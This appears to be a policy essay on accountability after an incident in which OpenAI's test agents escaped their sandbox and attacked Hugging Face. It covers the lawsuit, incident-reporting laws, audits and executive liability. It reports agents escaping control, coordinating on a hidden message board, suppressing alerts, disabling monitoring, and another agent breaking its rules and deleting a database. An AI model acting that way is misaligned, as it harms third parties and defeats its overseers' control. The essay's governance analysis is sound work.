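Rob Bonta, the California Attorney General, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation (a non-profit) and OpenAI Group PBC (the business). It also lists "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add other defendants later.

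The complaint makes two kinds of legal claim. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled its users and the public by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control. The second is that OpenAI has created a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The usual examples are polluted rivers and blocked roads. The state argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone with a computer on the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against a company's experiments.

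Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could hack and behaved unpredictably, but still removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says it also ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. His argument closely resembles the one about the driver with epilepsy, and it also depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. An intrusion of this general kind was foreseeable by July, because agents had already reached the internet in May and one had used someone else's exposed login to search Hugging Face for a file. However, nobody could have predicted the exact series of flaws the agents used.

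At a press conference, Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" and said that the people who create and operate them must accept responsibility (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Yet in his complaint he names none of those people. He blames an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, which is the problem of many hands again, because a culture can't be questioned in court. A state can sue an individual, as Florida did when it named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company in a lawsuit over harms it attributes to ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

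According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the state also alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is true, the gap looks bad, but it doesn't by itself prove concealment. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a forbidden web page and doing nothing there, and state reporting laws don't cover every incident. The state says nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they were trivial, because the company refused to give details of all the incidents. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

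The complaint is less fair to OpenAI when it says the company claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and OpenAI learned only of the connection to the attack from its conversation with Hugging Face the next day.

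The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up the profits from these practices, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the penalty for the two defendants would be up to $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be up to $5 billion.

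Other investigations and lawsuits may produce more evidence. The Federal Trade Commission is conducting its own investigation. Four days before Bonta sued, several non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). All of these claims are still allegations. If the cases go ahead, lawyers will be able to question OpenAI's staff under oath and could ask who approved the restart.

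### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company has worked constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

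He is right that other companies have had similar incidents. METR has documented dozens across the industry, and the non-profits' suit accuses five companies. But this is a better reason to sue more companies than to drop the case against one. Thompson rejected the similar excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway.

OpenAI's technical report contains a stronger defence. A company has to find out how dangerous a model is before it can decide on safeguards, and it can't find out if the safeguards stay on during the test. A lab that never ran such tests would be safer in the short term but more dangerous later. OpenAI also behaved well in some respects once it understood what had happened. It informed Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after, reported the flaws to the software's maker, and shut the research model down within a week. It says the incident didn't affect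 its own customers' data.

OpenAI adds that its products have protections that the test lacked. In early experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. This should reassure people who use the product, but it doesn't answer the complaint about what happens when OpenAI removes the protections. The need to test without safeguards is a reason to build a much stronger sandbox, which OpenAI says it is now doing.

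### Blameless reviews

OpenAI has reason to feel that its candour has been used against it. Bonta's complaint relies partly on the company's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside OpenAI were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI had looked less hard for such problems, or kept quiet about them, he would have had less to use.

Aviation and software companies have argued about this for decades, and many hold *blameless reviews* after a failure. The reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask what made the wrong action seem right. Google and Etsy, the online marketplace, helped popularize the method among software engineers, who use it to study outages. OpenAI's report resembles a blameless review because it describes employees by role and looks for causes mostly in software, training and procedures.

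The on-call advice of 27 June illustrates the case for the method. Whoever gave it knows what the alert looked like, whether any rule required a run to stop, and whether stopping one meant waking a vice-president. If they expect to lose their job, they'll tell the reviewers as little as possible. If the company fires them, the next person on call will have the same screen and rules, and will probably give the same advice.

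American aviation has tested this on a large scale. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes from pilots, controllers and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The scheme has received well over a million reports, so people do report mistakes when they feel safe, although the number of reports doesn't show how many accidents they prevented.

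Critics reply that blameless reviews, designed to protect the on-call engineer, also protect her bosses. An executive who restarts a dangerous test to meet a deadline gets the same anonymity as an engineer who misreads an alert. A company that reviews itself also decides how far back to look, so it can trace a failure to a software flaw without asking who refused to pay for a better sandbox. Defenders answer that the protection covers honest mistakes, not recklessness or cover-ups. That distinction is sensible, but someone has to apply it, and many honest mistakes look reckless in hindsight.

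A review could avoid some of this by identifying the position responsible for each major decision, without judging the person who held it. If a report showed that the head of research had approved the restart after reading a two-page summary, a reader could ask why the summary left out the message board without needing to know which engineer wrote it. OpenAI's report instead attributes the advice of 27 June to on-call staff, who probably had little authority, and doesn't attribute the restart to anyone. This begins to create a moral crumple zone, even if OpenAI didn't intend one.

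### Separating safety from enforcement

Aviation's main solution is to have one body find out what happened and another decide whom to punish. Under the international rules, safety investigations are meant only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. The Board can demand records and testimony. In return, the law keeps its accident reports, including its conclusions about the cause, out of lawsuits for damages. Injured people can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence, which can include facts the Board's investigators collected.

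This gives a witness a reason to talk without giving the company immunity. After the crash of Air France Flight 447, the safety investigators published their report 14 years before the convictions, so airlines could improve pilot training without waiting for the court.

Neither of the outside inquiries into OpenAI fits this model. METR's researchers had the right purpose, but they needed OpenAI's permission for their dates, their data and their published text. Bonta can demand evidence, but anything OpenAI gives him may help him win, so its lawyers have a strong reason to hand over as little as the law allows. A safety board for AI would combine the researchers' purpose with the legal power to get records. The on-call engineer could explain the events of 27 June to the board without her explanation appearing in Bonta's next filing.

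The protection has to be narrow, or a company could hide an embarrassing document by handing it to the safety board first. A reasonable rule would protect what people tell the board and the conclusions it draws, while leaving existing logs, emails and approvals open to everyone. Bonta could then still get any message approving the restart on 7 July.

A separate board would also cost money and duplicate some work. It would need staff who understand the most advanced models, and most such people work for the companies it would investigate. It couldn't write 91 pages about each of 80 incidents, so it would have to choose its cases. It would first need to hear about all 80 in enough detail to pick out the few that came close to disaster.

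## Reporting duties, audits and penalties

A safety board for AI would depend on companies reporting their incidents, and no American state required the biggest AI developers to do so until California's law took effect in January 2026. Similar duties begin in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Reporting is the mildest pressure outsiders can put on an AI company. An inspector can also check whether the company does what it claims, and a court or regulator can penalize the company, or someone who works there, for a failure. When American authorities have pursued security chiefs personally, they have accused them of hiding or misdescribing bad security, which is different from punishing the bad security itself.

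### What three states make companies disclose

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, was the first U.S. law of its kind. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, share much of SB 53's wording.

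| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
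| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle these risks | None in the Act | Yes, for staff who handle these risks |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Named officer or personal certification | No | No | No |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

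A developer's framework must explain how it identifies dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from models used only internally, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. The requirement to cover internal use is relevant to prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The definition of a *critical safety incident* is much narrower. It includes deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. It also includes harm from a *catastrophic risk*, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

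OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face and apparently caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents were taking a test, but it tested hacking rather than deceit, and it is debatable whether passing messages on a hidden board deceives anyone. The aviation industry learns a lot from near misses, but under these laws a developer that stops an escaped agent in time will often have nothing to report.

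The reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. But a developer that monitors its agents badly will have fewer facts, which gives it the same incentive to stay ignorant that Reed and colleagues found among users of AI.

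The reports go to state offices and are exempt from public-records laws. The offices will publish anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid and keeps useful details from attackers. It also prevents a company such as Hugging Face from learning through the reports that a particular customer's agents had escaped before.

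Employees can fill some of the gaps. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against employees who work on catastrophic risks and warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from such a risk, or of a breach of the law. OpenAI's on-call responders would probably qualify for this protection, but a salesperson who overheard them would have to rely on other laws. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. Every quarter, they must show the complaints to their directors and officers, but not to anyone a complaint accuses. In California, if an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent, though the state's general employment law gives some protection.

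None of this applies to the bank with the card assistant, because the bank doesn't train frontier models. If the assistant leaks customers' details in Europe, data protection law generally gives the bank 72 hours to tell the regulator.

### No signature required

None of the three states requires a developer to name the executive in charge of safety, or requires anyone at the company to certify that its reports are true. New York and Illinois ask for three named contacts, but the only duty they give the main contact is to receive the government's inquiries.

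Financial law is stricter. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American listed company have had to certify its accounts personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. New York's Department of Financial Services requires most of the banks and insurers it regulates to file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by both the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer. The department will also administer the RAISE Act. Since it decides what a developer's disclosure statement must contain, it might be able to ask AI companies for a signature too.

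The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. That is reasonable, because a supply chain involves many parties and the developer may be right. But it means the state can receive a full report of an incident without anyone accepting responsibility for it.

### What makes an auditor independent

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The final votes were 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Campaigners had also wanted audits in the California and New York laws, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that neither law ended up requiring them.

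Under the Illinois law, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who know the technical side of frontier safety, and must get whatever material the job reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. At OpenAI, by contrast, METR's researchers could see only what the company agreed to show them.

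The developer still chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the job again next year has an incentive to report favorably. Individual auditors' conflicts of interest only have to be disclosed in the report. The law doesn't require the developer to change auditors after a few years and doesn't clearly forbid the auditor from selling the developer other services.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors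 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. The results also may not carry over fully to AI, since pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

Illinois could copy the arrangement fairly easily, because it already charges large developers fees to run the law and could pay auditors from the same fund. Finding enough auditors to choose from would be harder, because most people who understand frontier models either work for the companies that build them or hope to work there.

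### What an audit can miss

An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, much of which requires the developer to follow its own framework. If the framework requires staff to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, an auditor could find an alert like the one at OpenAI on 27 June, see that the test continued and report a deviation. If the developer has promised only to "respond appropriately", the auditor would struggle to show that it had broken its framework.

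Auditors also have to sample. Suppose a developer runs 400 dangerous tests a year and agents escape in four of them. An auditor who examines 40 at random has about a 65% chance of missing all four. Asking for every test that set off an alert would work better, but the auditor would then depend on the developer's monitoring, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

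Paperwork can mislead an auditor. LiteLLM's staff had listed the exposed master key for cancellation, and an auditor who looked only at the list would have thought they were dealing with the problem. She would have had to try the key to find out whether it still worked. A yearly audit can also be out of date within weeks if the developer releases a new model or lets an existing one use more tools.

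The most promising part of the Illinois audit is the requirement to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. This would let an auditor ask who approved restarting a test two days after a break-in, and whether that person was free to refuse. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's includes this information about the 7 July restart. The lead auditor, who works outside the company being audited, must sign the audit and is the only person who certifies anything under these three laws.

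### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

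It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

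According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". The companies are right to work on this problem, since OpenAI's agents accessed systems that way in July.

However, none of the deadlines requires an auditor to finish by a particular date. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive no report for two years and still have met the deadline. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the Accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Its commitments are morally rather than legally binding, so nobody can sue a company for breaking them.

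Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the Accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. The best argument for the Accord is speed, because Illinois won't require an audit until 2028 and the companies can use the intervening year to learn which checks are useful before a legislature makes them compulsory. That argument holds only if the companies publish enough of the results for others to learn from them.

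The Accord may also have more legal force than its signatories expect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misleads consumers about its own practices. If a company advertises that an outside auditor monitors its models when the auditor has barely started, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, so he would know if a company fell behind. But he might be reluctant to expose the failure of an agreement he helps to run.

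### Approval and liability in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed going further, but none of their proposals is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares the three main bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to intervene case by case. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to start.

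These approaches would have affected the Hugging Face attack differently. A rule about approving releases would have done little to stop it, because OpenAI hadn't released the prototype and didn't intend to. Government evaluators working inside OpenAI might have seen the alerts in June, if their job included watching internal tests. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits the attack best, since Hugging Face was a third party and, as far as either company has established, nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to break in. The rule would also give developers a financial reason to build better sandboxes without requiring officials to design them.

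A developer could reasonably object that such a rule would make it pay for harms that careful work couldn't have prevented. The usual reply is that a company that profits from a risky activity should bear its costs, rather than the people it harms. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies held strictly liable for the agents they deploy may stop using agents altogether unless they can trace and insure the risk. They have an interest in this argument because they are promoting a design for tracing the risk, but insurers do need some way to estimate what they are covering.

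### Fines that a large company can ignore

The existing state fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Lawmakers originally wanted larger fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53's maximum was also once $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover for inadequate security, which would be $1 billion for the same developer.

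The states' fines also apply mainly to disclosure failures and broken commitments. An attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish a required document, misses a reporting deadline, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework, but not simply because it built an unsafe model. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework, but it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. When OpenAI finishes rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, readers should be able to see what it dropped and why.

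Victims can't sue under any of the three laws, but they and the states can still sue under other laws. California, for example, sued OpenAI under its older rules on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give people injured by AI products a stronger claim to compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable.

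Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to calculate drug doses, and an instruction hidden in a patient's file makes it double a dose. If both the product and the language model inside it were defective, the patient could claim her whole loss from either manufacturer, and the two companies would divide it between themselves. The attacker's role wouldn't reduce what they owed her. This is close to the arrangement that would suit the bank's customers, except that the patient claims from the manufacturers instead of the deployer.

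A court deciding whether a product was defective can consider cybersecurity requirements. It must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale, under a provision that Blycha and colleagues cite. So the manufacturer of Matthias's adaptive lift couldn't avoid liability just by showing that the lift had worked well when it left the factory.

The directive also lets a court order the companies to disclose relevant material, such as logs and test results, once the patient has made a plausible case. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the patient has shown that her explanation is likely. These rules would give suppliers that now benefit from withholding their files a good reason to disclose them.

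The directive does much less about data leaks. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A bank customer whose account details reached a stranger may have suffered none of these. PocketOS couldn't have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database, because only individuals can claim. The directive also exempts free software that people supply outside any business, so the integrator would have to answer for the volunteer's translation model.

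In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more of these harms. It dealt with claims that depend on someone's fault, including claims against companies that only use AI. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

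Companies had reasonably complained about overlapping rules, since the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive were both new. But people harmed in ways the surviving directive doesn't cover, such as by a biased hiring tool, still have to prove their case under national laws that mostly predate AI. The bank's customer is better off than most of them because EU data protection law already lets her claim compensation from the bank, even for distress, and the bank has to prove that its security was adequate.

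### The FTC and the rogue agent

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU directive, so the FTC relies on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation may find nothing unlawful, but it lets a regulator question individuals.

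At a Reuters event in September, Ferguson said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what people had told it to do.

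The two best-documented cases don't support that last claim. PocketOS's agent broke its written rules, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. People decided which credentials the PocketOS agent could reach and which safeguards OpenAI switched off, and they can answer for those decisions even if the agents then did something they didn't want.

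He doesn't think an AI developer is responsible for everything its customers do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought a company that sells a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay, which the FTC accused of exaggerating what its AI could do.

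This rule makes sense when customers misuse a product. It is less helpful when an agent causes harm that no customer asked for, because there is no wrongdoer whose plans the developer could have known about. A court would instead have to decide whether the developer took enough care, and Ferguson's remarks don't settle how much care is enough. Brinsa notes that the remarks aren't law. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It normally obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

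### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

Two American cases have shaped what security chiefs think could happen to them. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had put malicious code into an update of Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, including several US government departments.

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, who had run its security, for fraud. SolarWinds had described strong password and access controls in a statement on its website, while Brown and his colleagues were discussing serious weaknesses internally. The SEC's complaint quoted a presentation in which Brown warned that critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state".

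The SEC also argued that the company's poor cybersecurity breached an American law requiring listed companies to keep adequate internal accounting controls. If this argument had succeeded, the SEC could have punished companies for weak security even when they had told the truth about it. In July 2024 a judge rejected the argument because accounting controls concern a company's financial records. He also dismissed most of the rest of the case, but let the SEC pursue its claim that the website statement was misleading.

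The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, with no penalty for Brown or SolarWinds, so no court decided whether he had misled anyone. But he had spent two years as a defendant. The case also showed that a regulator can later use a security chief's honest internal warning as evidence against her if the company's public claims were rosier.

### Joe Sullivan and Uber

Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief in November 2016, when two hackers told the company they had stolen data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. They had found a key to Uber's cloud storage in its engineers' code, much as the PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had given it sworn testimony about the company's security ten days before the hackers contacted the company.

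He didn't tell the FTC about the new breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant to reward researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they hadn't taken any data. A new chief executive made the breach public a year later.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. Sullivan's lawyers argued that he had protected customers by getting the hackers to delete the data, and that others at Uber were responsible for deciding whether to disclose the breach.

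The surviving claim against Brown concerned what SolarWinds told the public, and Sullivan's crimes concerned what he hid after the theft. Neither man faced punishment simply because hackers got in. If Sullivan had reported the theft promptly, prosecutors would have had no such case against him, even though the key in the code was a bad mistake. The FTC is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and anyone there who deliberately hid an incident from the agency could face a similar charge.

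Many security chiefs still regard Sullivan as a scapegoat, partly because he had told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, about the payment. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick. Sullivan can be guilty and still have been singled out for prosecution from among several people involved.

### Whether AI executives should be personally liable

The FTC has come closer to holding an executive responsible for bad security itself. In January 2023 it finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a breach exposed data on about 2.5 million people. The order contained no fine, but if Rellas runs another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has a proper security programme. One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected to naming him because she thought the FTC was substituting its judgement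 for the company's about which risks deserve a chief executive's attention.

Supporters of personal liability think it would make executives take safety commitments more seriously. Suppose that delaying a release for a month to finish a promised safety test would cost a developer $100 million, while skipping the test carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is only $100,000, so the company has almost no financial reason to wait. An executive who faced a 10% chance of a career-ending ban would probably want the test finished, because she alone would suffer the ban, while the $100 million would go mainly to shareholders.

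A company can't serve an employee's ban or prison sentence, but it may be able to pay the employee's fine, depending on the rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff, but many American companies promise to cover executives' legal costs and buy insurance for them. A law that relied on personal fines would need a similar prohibition, or shareholders would end up paying them.

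The main argument against personal liability is that it may fall on the wrong person. A company that has to name someone will be tempted to name a compliance officer with an impressive title and no power to stop a release. Requiring the chief executive's signature prevents that, but chief executives who certify accounts often make their subordinates certify their own departments first. This can be useful, because each manager has to check what she knows, but it can also recreate the moral crumple zone by leaving the most junior signatory the most exposed to liability.

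Personal liability could also deter good candidates. AI companies already compete for the few people who understand the safety of advanced models, and those people could instead take research jobs with no legal risk. A company can attract them with higher pay and generous insurance, though the insurance weakens the deterrent the law was meant to create. Legislators have accepted this risk for banks and essential services, as in Britain's Senior Managers regime and the EU's NIS2 directive. An AI security chief could fairly object that competent management is much better understood in banking.

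Investigators worry most about how liability affects candour. If an executive's liability depends on what she knew, her staff may start giving her bad news by phone to avoid leaving a written record. If it depends on whether an incident happened, everyone has a reason not to classify an event as an incident. An engineer who might have explained an ignored alert to a safety board would speak to a lawyer first.

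These objections are much weaker against punishing executives for lying than against punishing them for bad outcomes. An executive can avoid signing a statement she knows is false without predicting what an AI agent will do, and if she could be punished for leaving something out, she has a reason to want her staff's bad news early. A law could require the executive who controls the budget and the release date to certify each year who is responsible for safety, which incidents the company has found and which of its promises it hasn't kept. It could reserve personal penalties for knowingly false certificates and deliberate concealment, and protect anyone who reports a mistake promptly, as American aviation does.

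Such a certificate would address California's complaint that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only some of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents, because an executive who had to sign the public list would have had a strong reason to ask whether it was complete. It wouldn't make a careless but honest executive personally liable for a breach. The company would still owe compensation, and a regulator could bar her from similar work if she had ignored warnings that a competent person would have acted on.
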